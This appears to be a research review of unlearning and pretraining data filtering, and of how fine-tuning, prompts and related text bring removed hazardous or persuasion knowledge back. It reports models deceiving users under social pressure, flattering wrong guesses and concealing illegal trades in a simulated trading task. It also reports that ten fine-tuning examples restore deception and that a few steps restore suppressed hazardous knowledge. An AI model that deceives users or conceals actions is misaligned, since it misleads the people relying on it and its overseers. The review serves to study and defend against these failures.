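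It had in fact wrecked the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was about a thousand times higher than before on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A model in that state can't answer questions about biology or anything else, and a little retraining doesn't repair it. Three more methods showed almost no return of knowledge because they had barely changed the model. Models that had forgotten something and still worked regained 5.9 to 30.2 points.

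Chen and colleagues deliberately produced the same illusion by adding random noise to a model's weights. The noise removed hardly any knowledge, since the noisy model answered 56.2% of hazardous cybersecurity questions correctly before retraining, compared with 58.3% for the original. But its accuracy fell by 2.7 points during retraining, while the pruned model's fell by only 1.2, so noise appeared to be the more robust method by that measure.

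Unlearning can also make a model useless without permanently removing the targeted knowledge. In one of their TOFU experiments, gradient ascent reduced the model's usefulness to zero and its score on the forgotten answers to 0.033. One pass of training on the retain set brought usefulness back to 0.60 and raised the score on the forgotten answers to 0.39. A developer who repaired the model with this harmless data would also have restored much of the forgotten material.

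### The removals that held

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, whose method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea" to the questions in the forget set. Other methods also train towards a refusal, but JensUn is new in using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the model's answer is from the target. This measure has an upper limit, and its gradient is small at first. If the model initially gives the target word a probability of 0.001, the gradient with respect to the model's output has a size of about 0.007, compared with about 2.0 for the more usual Kullback–Leibler divergence. Training on the retain set can therefore offset the early changes, and the developer can continue unlearning for longer without breaking the model.

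They tested it on 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining about five historical events: the *Challenger* disaster, the Salem witch trials, the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and the Battle of Talas. A fact counted as remembered if the model gave it in response to even one of many rewordings of the question. The original model remembered 76% of the facts and the unlearned model none. An automated judge rated the unlearned model's general answers nearly as good as the original's, so damage to its general abilities doesn't explain the result.

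Retraining restored little of the forgotten knowledge. After training on unrelated facts, the model recalled 3% of the forgotten ones. After training on the retain set, which covers neighboring events, a model that had 200 steps of unlearning recalled 23%, but one that had 400 recalled 3%. In the test most like Deeb and Roger's, the researchers retrained on questions about two of the five events and tested the model on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew these events as well as the others, it would have answered about 46 correctly. When the researchers retrained on ten of the 20 Salem questions, the model recovered one of the other ten.

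Dang and colleagues report a more mixed result. They changed the target of the misdirection from a random direction to a meaningful one, such as the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to truthfulness. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge. Training on a few examples from the forget set or on closely related subjects restored it fully, though the number needed depended on the target. Five biology documents from the forget set raised the biology score from 26.8% to 59.0% with the random target, but left it at around 25% with the truthfulness target. With the random target, five cybersecurity documents also raised the biology score, to 58.1%. The researchers had removed both subjects together by pushing them in the same direction, so undoing one removal probably undid the other.

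### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining data. Chen and colleagues found that the knowledge returned almost completely after ten passes over data that included the forgotten answers, while Singh and colleagues counted only answers left out of the retraining data. The length of training is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, which would be about 400 passes through the 40 questions if they used 16 examples per step, as in their other runs.

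Deeb and Roger warn that tests can overstate robustness when the model learned the facts in an extra round of fine-tuning, as in TOFU, instead of in pretraining. This is a reason for caution about the rewording remedy and the pruning method's results on TOFU, but it doesn't apply to JensUn, which removed facts learned in pretraining.

Knowing which method was used doesn't help much either in predicting whether the knowledge will return. RMU did badly in tests by Łucki and colleagues and by Ataee and Triantafillou, but when Singh and colleagues used it to remove historical facts, training on unrelated facts raised accuracy only from 12% to 14%. Their version also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge exam by ten points, so they may have applied it more forcefully.

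It remains unclear why JensUn's effect lasts. Yoon and colleagues found that training a model to refuse, with the preference methods companies use for safety, left facts even easier to recover than standard unlearning methods did. JensUn also trains a model to refuse, yet the facts mostly did not return. Its longer unlearning may reach more of the places where a fact is stored, or it may only suppress the fact more strongly. The number of recovered answers was still rising slowly between 600 and 1,000 steps, which fits either explanation. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Ataee and Triantafillou tested JensUn, so the most favorable result so far rests on one group's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

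### What carries over to persuasion

None of these experiments removed persuasion knowledge, so we can only infer how it would behave. The clearest difference is that the researchers chose facts that don't depend on each other. Knowing who died first at Salem doesn't help with the date of a battle in Central Asia. Persuasion techniques, however, draw on shared knowledge. A model that relearns how to open a negotiation with a high price has also relearned something about what buyers expect, which helps it present a discount or invent a rival bidder. Retraining on one technique could therefore strengthen several others, and 9 out of 60 may be too low an estimate of how much would return. Unlearning one technique could also weaken related ones, which might help the developer but could damage useful skills such as explaining a vaccine to a worried parent.

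The same connections make the held-out test harder to interpret. Suppose a developer removes knowledge of both anchoring and flattery, retrains the model on anchoring, and finds that it flatters well again. The knowledge of flattery may have survived in the weights, or the model may have worked it out from what the retraining taught it about people. To tell which happened, the developer would need to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned either technique. This is easy with TOFU because it covers fictional writers, whom a model knows about only if someone teaches it. For persuasion, the developer would need to pretrain a second model on text filtered to exclude both techniques.

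JensUn also relies on questions to which the model can reply "No idea". That suits "What is the decoy effect?", but a salesperson's skill isn't contained in any single answer. A forget set for that skill would have to consist of conversations. If Yoon and colleagues are right about sentence structure, any later training on similarly structured conversations might bring the skill back. Customer service transcripts have a similar structure, and a company has good reasons to train on them.

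## Filtering before pretraining, and how much fine-tuning undoes it

If a filter works, the model has to learn the removed topic from new text, because it has no hidden knowledge of it for later training to recover. How much training that takes depends on how much of the topic the filter missed and how fast the model learns the rest. Experiments on biology and medicine seem to disagree widely. In one, filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the removed topic, while in another, 0.10 million tokens were enough to catch up with an unfiltered model.

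### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that was normal except that it had little knowledge of the biology relevant to bioweapons. They started from 24,453 scientific documents that the WMDP team had collected on the subject, and had a language model extract key terms from them. A program then searched all the training data for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this filter, which took little computation because searching for words requires no AI model.

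In the full pipeline, the other documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labeled examples. It is meant to let harmless documents back in, such as a leaflet about washing lettuce that mentions pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. For the web text, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of them. For the later material, they discarded 9.36% of documents when they used the keyword list alone and 4.96% when they added the classifier. They preferred losing harmless documents to letting hazardous ones through. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained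 on the full 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data.

Filtering did no visible harm to general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. Measuring what the models knew about hazardous biology was harder, because a model can beat chance on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest option on WMDP's biology questions gives a score of 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the model the options, and compared the probability it assigned to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

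### Ten thousand steps

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for two passes through the same 24,453 documents, which came to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This took 17 hours on two chips. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models remained resistant for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards.

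When the researchers repeated the procedure with unrelated text from Wikipedia, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. The same training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on the text it is meant to forget. This is the more useful result for developers, because it means a company that updates a filtered model with ordinary text has much less to worry about than one that relied on unlearning.

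One attack, which directly adjusted the model's internal activity, did raise its multiple-choice scores, but not its scores on the version without options. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the model to take tests better. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge, since they had trained it only until it passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Filtering might be less effective for a model that learns more from each document.

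O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning isn't a lot, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They hope the scarcity of good training material will be a bigger obstacle, noting that the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. That obstacle would hardly exist for persuasion, since any bookshop sells sales manuals.

Deep Ignorance also tested mixing false versions of the hazardous documents, written by Claude, into the later training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them exploit cues in the questions. Training a model on a made-up psychology of persuasion could backfire in the same way.

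### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is medical, such as a sentence about *E. coli* on a page about hydroponic vegetables. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how common this mixing is. Only about 23% of the documents in their collection of educational web pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half the tokens in those were medical. A document filter would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and leave medical text in many of the pages it kept.

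A model can learn a surprising amount from scattered sentences. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

Their filter labels individual tokens. The developer can leave the medical tokens visible as context without training the model to predict them, or can replace them with a placeholder, which worked better. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the placeholder predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on medical articles, the placeholder model needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

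Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything doubtful and training a larger model, which can still learn general knowledge from the remaining text but performs somewhat worse overall.

Token classifiers also worked well when trained on coarse or weak labels. One trained on document labels worked almost as well as one trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels outperformed its teacher, while a large document classifier did worse than its teacher. This is somewhat encouraging for persuasion, where a developer might be able to label whole sales scripts but not the exact words that persuade. However, the study's definition of medicine excluded psychology, so the models still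 learned whatever psychology the web pages contained.

### Storing a topic in weights that can be deleted

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, leave the unwanted text in the training data and control which weights learn from it. They call the method selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic, say biology. Training then treats a document in one of three ways, depending on its label:

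- If the label is biology, the algorithm works out how every weight should change, but sets the change to zero for all weights outside the reserved part.
- If the label is confidently something else, the algorithm switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- If the label is uncertain, the whole model trains as usual.

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, and most of the biology goes with them.

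The method has an advantage over filtering when some of the text is mislabeled. The researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. A filter that missed this much would let the model learn from all of it. After the deletion, their model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount.

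This happens because the reserved weights get good at Spanish early, so later Spanish text mostly changes those weights, even when it is unlabeled. The leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this test was tiny by current standards.

The researchers also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method, selective gradient masking, with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted unseen biology articles as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 85 million tokens of biology after weak filtering, 92 million after either strict filtering or selective gradient masking, and 13 million after RMU.

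So the method was no more durable than a strict filter, but it preserved more of the neighboring subjects. It reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less computation would. Removing articles on the military and warfare produced a similar pattern of forgetting, so the effect isn't limited to science. But articles about battles are easier to label than attempts to persuade someone.

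### Training against a topic during pretraining

Text that a filter removes can also serve as a negative example. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) rank documents by medical content and remove the highest-ranked until they have cut 20% of all tokens. They pretrain the model on the rest and, after every 50 ordinary steps, take one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%.

Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model. During pretraining, however, the ordinary training steps repair most of the general damage before the next gradient ascent step, and the extra computation is about 2%. For a model with 521 million parameters, gradient ascent after pretraining raised the amount of training needed to relearn the removed knowledge by 6% over filtering alone, while gradient ascent during pretraining raised it 13.5-fold.

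If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it as usual, and suppression helps only if its effect extends beyond the flagged documents. It did extend to some degree, since the models also got worse at medical exam questions. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, filtering only removes it from the training data, but suppression trains the model against it.

Glarou and Jaggi therefore used two cutoffs. The one for filtering caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. They used a much higher cutoff to choose negative examples, so 94% of those were medical, but it missed about half of the medical documents. Existing classifiers for persuasion techniques are so unreliable that a developer with a similar one might not find a cutoff that works for either purpose.

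### What relearning cost at one billion parameters

Glarou and Jaggi compared four ways of removing medical knowledge in models with 1.03 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed, and counted the tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. Their measure was loss, the average over all tokens of

−log p(token | preceding text),

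which is lower when the model predicts better.

Pretraining used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens. The shares in the table are the fine-tuning tokens divided by this number. For example, the share for suppression is 2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion, or about 0.010%. The last two columns show how much higher each model's loss on exam questions was than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

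| Method | Tokens to match unfiltered model | Share of pretraining | Medical questions | Biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | +1.27 | +0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | +4.69 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.0011% | +3.04 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | +4.09 | +0.59 |

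Relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after filtering alone. This ratio grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters. Suppression also damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than token filtering or RMU did.

The RMU model began with the highest loss on medical questions but caught up about 14 times sooner than the suppressed model. A tester who examined the models only before fine-tuning would have misjudged which one better resisted relearning.

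All four numbers are small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model caught up in two or three steps and the suppressed model in about 51. That difference might matter to a developer whose next update happens to include a few medical articles, but it would barely slow down anyone who wanted the knowledge back.

### Why 300 million tokens and 0.10 million can both be right

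O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack, about 3,000 times as many as it took to undo document filtering here. Part of the gap comes from the scale of pretraining, but their attack still equaled 0.055% of the 550 billion tokens their models had trained on, about 110 times the corresponding share for the billion-parameter model.

Model size probably doesn't explain the rest. Glarou and Jaggi needed slightly fewer tokens to undo document filtering as models grew, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. If that trend continued, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would be easier to restore. The filters also differ, but Glarou and Jaggi removed a larger share of their data than O'Brien and colleagues did. But medicine is a much broader topic than hazardous biology, so more of it may have survived in the remaining text.

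The two groups also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked for precise answers, such as which mutations appeared when a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The other group measured loss on PubMed articles, which is an average over every token, including those in sentences like "We randomly assigned patients to two groups." A model can learn how medical researchers write within a few steps, and its average loss will fall a lot before it has learned much medicine. The filtered model was also catching up with an unfiltered model that had trained on educational web pages and so had seen less of this kind of writing.

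A further test by Glarou and Jaggi supports this explanation. They fine-tuned the filtered model with 521 million parameters until it matched the unfiltered one on PubMed, which took 0.12 million tokens, and then tested it on medical questions. Its loss on these had been 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and was now 1.54 above, so it had become slightly worse at the questions while catching up on the articles. The figure of 0.10 million tokens therefore shouldn't be read as the amount of text that restores medical knowledge.

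Average loss doesn't always recover quickly, however. Shilov and colleagues also measured it, on a much smaller model, and found that a filtered model needed at least 85 million tokens of biology to match the unfiltered one. That is more than half as much biology as the weak filter had removed, which looks like learning the subject from the beginning. The unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, about 137 million tokens, and the test used more articles of the same kind. The amount of retraining needed depends heavily on how good the comparison model is at the particular test.

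### Which case persuasion resembles

Applying these results to persuasion again requires inference. The research literature on biases seems most similar to hazardous biology, because its findings are precise and a tester can ask for them directly. If a filter removed most of it, fine-tuning on unrelated text probably wouldn't bring it back. The main weakness is that ideas such as loss aversion have many popular accounts, and the model could learn them from any the filter missed.

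The skill of persuading people looks more like medicine as Glarou and Jaggi measured it, but it is worse in one respect, because fast gains in style would count as gains in the skill itself. The quick recovery on PubMed was misleading because learning to write like a doctor doesn't teach a model medicine, whereas learning to talk like a trusted adviser is a large part of learning to persuade.

A half-hour sales call is roughly 6,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is about 17 calls, 2.09 million is about 350, and 305 million is about 50,000. A company that fine-tunes its model on recorded calls could pass 350 calls on the first day. If the skill returned as fast as the loss on PubMed did, even suppression would offer little protection against an ordinary product update. Filtering alone might still work after several updates if the skill returned as slowly as the precise biology did.

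There may also be less to relearn if filtering hardly weakens the skill. Even for medicine, removing 20% of the training text raised the billion-parameter model's loss on PubMed by only 0.21 before any fine-tuning. The increase could be smaller for persuasion.

Selective gradient masking seems best suited to a topic this hard to label, because it is designed to cope with missed examples. But it worked on Spanish because Spanish text uses its own words and grammar, so the reserved weights had something distinct to specialize in. A model might use much the same weights to flatter a customer as to reassure a patient. Deleting those weights could make the model tactless, while keeping the shared ones would also keep the flattery. Suppression has the same problem more directly, because using fundraising scripts as negative examples would also train the model against phrases that have honest uses.

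## A direct test: deception under social pressure, unlearned and relearned

In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna tested how a habit similar to flattery responds to removal, which experiments on biology, medicine and invented authors can't show. The model tells users that a false belief is true because it has instructions to please them. A model that did this to a rater would be exploiting the rater's ignorance for a better score. Tang and Khanna removed the habit almost completely, then brought it back with ten training examples.

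### The same question with and without pressure

The test used two publicly available reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, QwQ-32B and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (R1 for short). When asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, R1 correctly answers Darwin. In the pressured version, the user adds a guess that the answer is Sydney. R1 also gets a system prompt, with standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, to keep the user happy by agreeing. R1 then replies that Sydney is absolutely correct and cites a real submarine attack on Sydney Harbour that took place in May.

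Tang and Khanna collected such pairs automatically. They asked the model each question neutrally and under pressure, and kept the pair only if the neutral answer was right and the pressured answer affirmed the user's mistake. Of 7,268 candidates, 36.5% passed for QwQ and 17.6% for R1. They added a smaller number of cases in which the system prompt gives the model a role that conflicts with telling the truth, such as a Purdue Pharma spokesperson answering a journalist's question about OxyContin. They trained each model on 500 of its own pairs.

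The unlearning has to target the link from the social pressure to the false answer. Ordinary unlearning would remove a fact or make a particular answer less likely, and neither would work here. If the model forgot that the Japanese bombed Darwin, it couldn't give the honest answer. If it only became unlikely to say "Sydney", it would get questions about the Opera House wrong and could still agree with every other mistake.

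### Suppression, distillation and PACT

One way to try to break the link is to suppress the deceptive response with NPO, which trains the model against that response without training it to give a different one. On R1, NPO left a quarter of the answers deceptive. In a sample of 40 questions, R1 answered 18 truthfully under pressure before NPO and 11 after it. On QwQ, NPO lowered the deception rate to 2.5%, but most of the answers the researchers checked still flattered the user and omitted only the false claim. One told a user who was wrong that "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!"

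The opposite approach gives the model something to imitate. Let x be the question, c⁺ the pressured context, and h the reasoning and answer that the original model wrote without pressure. Counterfactual distillation minimizes

average of −log p(h | x, c⁺),

so the model learns to respond under pressure as it used to respond without it. This removed nearly all the deception in both models. But the model had written h without seeing any system prompt, so the training also taught it to reason as if there were none. Tang and Khanna call the result context blindness. When a system prompt asked the distilled models to keep a surprise party or a similar secret from the user, they kept 2 secrets out of 30. QwQ's compliance with an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Scores on standard math and knowledge tests barely moved, because those tests have no system prompt to ignore.

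Their own method, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), changes the example that the model imitates. Before the honest reasoning, it inserts a short acknowledgment, a, which notes the instruction to agree and the user's guess, and says that "agreeing with something I think is false would be dishonest". PACT also trains the model to keep its original responses to 390 harmless system prompts, which ask for a certain format, a role or a secret. It minimizes

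average of −log p(a followed by h | x, c⁺) + average of −log p(r | s, u),

where r is the original model's response to a user's message u under a harmless system prompt s. Both parts turned out to be necessary. With the acknowledgment alone, QwQ kept only 9 of the 30 secrets. With the harmless prompts alone, it kept 26, but its reasoning mentioned the user in only 40% of pressured responses, compared with nearly all of them before.

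| Method | Deception, QwQ | Deception, R1 | Secrets kept, QwQ | Secrets kept, R1 | Instructions followed, QwQ | Instructions followed, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 50.4% | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 94.2% | 82.4% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| Distillation | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 74.8% | 54.8% |
| PACT | 1.0% | 2.5% | 28 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 93.6% | 81.4% |

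The deception figures come from questions that the models had not trained on, 286 for QwQ and 120 for R1, with three answers to each. A program flagged a question if any of the answers affirmed the user's mistake. A language model then judged the flagged answers, and counted one as deceptive only if the tested model did not make the same claim without pressure. Nobody compared these judgments with human ones, but the accuracy figures support the result. After PACT, QwQ was right about 73% of the time both with and without pressure, whereas the original QwQ was right only 5% of the time under pressure.

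PACT made the models less willing to accept users' suggestions, even correct ones. On questions QwQ couldn't answer unaided, its agreement with users who suggested the correct answer fell from 82% to 30%, and with users who suggested a wrong one from 58% to 4%. Refusing to agree is reasonable when the model can't distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones. But R1 also agreed less often with correct users on questions it could answer, down from 96% to 77%.

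The removal extended somewhat beyond its training examples. Tang and Khanna tested this on the distilled models, which learned the same answers as the PACT models. With no system prompt, a setting closer to everyday flattery, the original QwQ agreed deceptively 8.8% of the time and the distilled one never did. For R1, the rate dropped from 16.9% to 3.9%. Lying in an assigned role fell by about half. In a simulated trading job that none of the training pairs covered, the distilled models made fewer illegal trades, but when they did, they concealed them as often as before.

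None of this removed any persuasion knowledge. PACT changes what the model does under pressure, and even trains it to identify what the user would like to hear and state it in its reasoning. Skladany's ban would instead keep a model ignorant of people's weaknesses. The study is therefore evidence about removing a disposition, and it can't show whether a model that knew less about those weaknesses would relearn the disposition more slowly.

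### Ten examples bring the behavior back

Tang and Khanna then fine-tuned the unlearned models on pressured questions with deceptive answers, taking one training step per example. The table shows how often the models affirmed a user's mistake on other questions. These rates are based on the program's flags without the judge's corrections, so they are somewhat higher than the ones above. Measured the same way, the original models affirmed the mistake 71.1% (QwQ) and 63.1% (R1) of the time.

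| Model and method | Before | Ten pairs from the forget set | Ten sycophancy pairs | Ten pairs from unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| R1, distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | not run | 80.6% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | not run | 77.7% |

An outsider can do this without the forget set, since ten new questions worked about as well. On QwQ, only three of the ten forget-set pairs involved agreeing with a user's guess, and the other seven came from the role-playing cases. The separate run with ten sycophancy pairs raised the PACT model's rate of false agreement slightly above the original model's. PACT's acknowledgment of the pressure gave almost no protection.

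Some of this could be new learning, because the examples show the model exactly what to do. To estimate how much, the researchers gave the same ten forget-set pairs to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had not previously affirmed the user's mistake. With the pairs, QwQ affirmed the mistake on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%. The PACT versions, given the same pairs, affirmed it on 59.3% of all questions for QwQ and 78.6% for R1. If PACT had erased the behavior, the models would have had to learn it from scratch, and ten examples should have had a weaker effect. The stronger effect suggests that the behavior was still in the weights and that the examples reactivated it.

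The comparison probably overstates the difference. The original model is likely hard to sway on the questions where it resisted the user, which would lower the 44% and the 31% regardless of what PACT did. For QwQ the gap is only 15 points. A model that had never learned the habit would be a better control, but it would be hard to obtain because ordinary text is full of people agreeing with each other.

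The models' activations are separate evidence that the behavior was hidden. After distillation, a simple classifier could still use them to tell pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy. In an early layer, the direction separating the two kinds of prompt had hardly changed. In a late layer, the activations for pressured prompts had moved to the opposite side, from +176 to −171 on QwQ. The model still seems to detect the pressure and then apply a correction in its late layers, which a few training steps can cancel. QwQ relearned the behavior just as fast when the researchers made the edit bigger, either by using an adapter (a small set of added weights that holds the edit) with four times the capacity or by training on the whole forget set.

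### Further training on honest answers

Tang and Khanna also ran a test closer to a routine update, which wouldn't normally contain deceptive answers written to order. They trained models for 100 steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions, asked without pressure. They tested the distilled models and two versions of distillation hardened against relearning, but not PACT. In the plain distilled models, flagged answers rose only from 1.1% to 2.2% on QwQ and from 4.9% to 5.8% on R1. The hardened versions ended at 2.6% or less on QwQ, and at 5.8% and 10.7% on R1. PACT would probably behave similarly, since it teaches the same answers.

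This is the most encouraging result in the study. Ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous biology that RMU suppressed, so this behavior seems harder to restore by accident than those facts were. But the test was gentle, because the distilled models had just learned to give honest answers of this kind and the extra training gave them more of the same. Fine-tuning on a company's customer service transcripts would be a harder test, since they would include many conversations in which an agent humors a customer who is wrong.

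Approval training reinforces the model's own responses, whereas all of these tests used supervised examples, which train the model to imitate responses somebody else has chosen. After PACT, QwQ still affirmed users' mistakes on about 1% of the questions. That might be often enough for a reward model to reinforce the behavior if raters prefer agreement, but the study didn't test this.

### Hardening and its price

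The main hardened version simulates the attack during unlearning. At each step, the algorithm trains a temporary copy of the model for 16 steps on a deceptive answer, measures how honest the copy is, and adjusts the real model so that the next copy will stay more honest. This takes about ten times as much computation per step. After training on ten pairs from the forget set, the hardened models affirmed the user's mistake on only 4.0% (QwQ) and 10.7% (R1) of questions.

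The protection didn't last much longer. After 25 pairs, QwQ was back at 85.7% and R1 had reached 24.3%, which rose to 67.0% after 50 pairs. Ten pairs were also enough if the attacker tripled the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. QwQ then reached 72.9% and R1 49.5%. Even one day's conversations would give a developer far more than 25 training examples, so hardening of this strength couldn't be relied on if those conversations rewarded false agreement.

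Hardening also made the models worse at using context. The hardened models complied with system prompts 70.6% of the time on QwQ and 45.0% on R1, compared with 89.4% and 64.2% for distilled models trained on the same pairs. QwQ went from keeping 20 secrets to 2, though R1 improved from 5 to 12. Tang and Khanna suggest combining the rehearsed attack with PACT, whose harmless prompts might prevent some of this damage, but they haven't tried it.

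### Other attempts to unlearn sycophancy

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove five personas (consistent ways of answering), including a sycophantic one. They also compared responses to the same question under two system prompts, one demanding flattery and the other asking for honest support. They scored forgetting from 0, where the persona dominates every answer, to 100, where it never appears. Their method, which shifts the model's internal activity before it begins to answer, raised the sycophancy score from 3.6 to 100 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the score reached only 52.8 on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. NPO's results again varied widely by model, from 99.5 on the same Llama to 0 on a smaller Gemma.

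Unlike Tang and Khanna, Li and colleagues did not test relearning. They left evaluation after further fine-tuning to future work and tested persistence only with prompts. Another language model reworded each request five times to try to bring the flattery back. Counting the most sycophantic of the five answers, the Llama model's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5. So prompts could bring back some of the persona without further training.

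Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) did test relearning in *RepSelect*, with more hopeful results. They argue that unlearning is usually shallow because it changes directions in the model's internal activity that ordinary text also activates, and later fine-tuning reverses those changes. Their method damps the 512 most prominent directions in the unlearning update, so the edit mostly changes features specific to the forget set. Before calculating the update, they briefly train the model towards the unwanted behavior, because a tendency the model normally suppresses is hard to locate.

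For sycophancy, they unlearned 250 flattering responses and then fine-tuned the model for ten passes over 250 others, a much longer attack than Tang and Khanna's ten steps. They measured the average probability the model assigned to each token of 200 other flattering responses. On all three models, the reduction in this probability that remained after relearning was at least four times as large as with the best of five standard methods, including NPO and RMU.

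The standard methods are easy to outperform, since relearning almost completely reversed their effect on tendencies. Measuring a tendency by the probability of particular texts can also mislead because, as Sondej and colleagues point out, small reductions add up over an answer. If each token becomes 13% less likely, as in their test on abusive answers about animals, a given 50-token answer keeps only about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But a model can still flatter someone in other words. When Li and colleagues used NPO against impoliteness, the model reproduced far less of its old rude answers, yet its forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because it was rude in new ways. The *RepSelect* results could reflect a deep removal of sycophancy or partly a change of wording. Counting how often the model affirms a false belief after relearning, as Tang and Khanna did, would help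 distinguish the two.

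## Return through prompts, retrieved documents and related text

Li, Shi and colleagues used unlearning to suppress flattery, then brought some of it back just by rewording their requests, because the habit was still in the weights. But a prompt can also give a model knowledge that its weights never contained, so even a perfect filter on the training data can't guarantee that the model will lack that knowledge once people start using it.

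### Describing the missing idea

Language models can use in-context learning to pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that this ability makes removing knowledge an incomplete way to control what a model does.

They illustrate this with a model that has learned about three animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes the tiger, the model must still keep "big" and "striped" to recognize a zebra, so it can reason about tigers again when a user mentions a big striped cat. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would lose the zebra too. Similarly, a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but has learned enough chemistry might work out a recipe if someone describes a substance with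 the right properties under another name.

The argument applies to filtering as well as unlearning, because unlearning can at best match a model that never saw the material. However, the paper reports no experiment, and the argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. Knowing that a bomb explodes is very little help in making one. But a model that knows about shops can use the decoy effect once it is told that a seller can promote a product by offering a slightly worse one beside it at the same price.

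Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to have limits too, because the meaning of a request often depends on context. For example, "Make this offer sound urgent" is a reasonable request if the offer really ends tonight.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use hazardous biology information given in the prompt. They had Claude write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer from memory and a nonexpert would find hard alone but trivial after reading the abstract. The models answered the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it in the prompt ("open-book").

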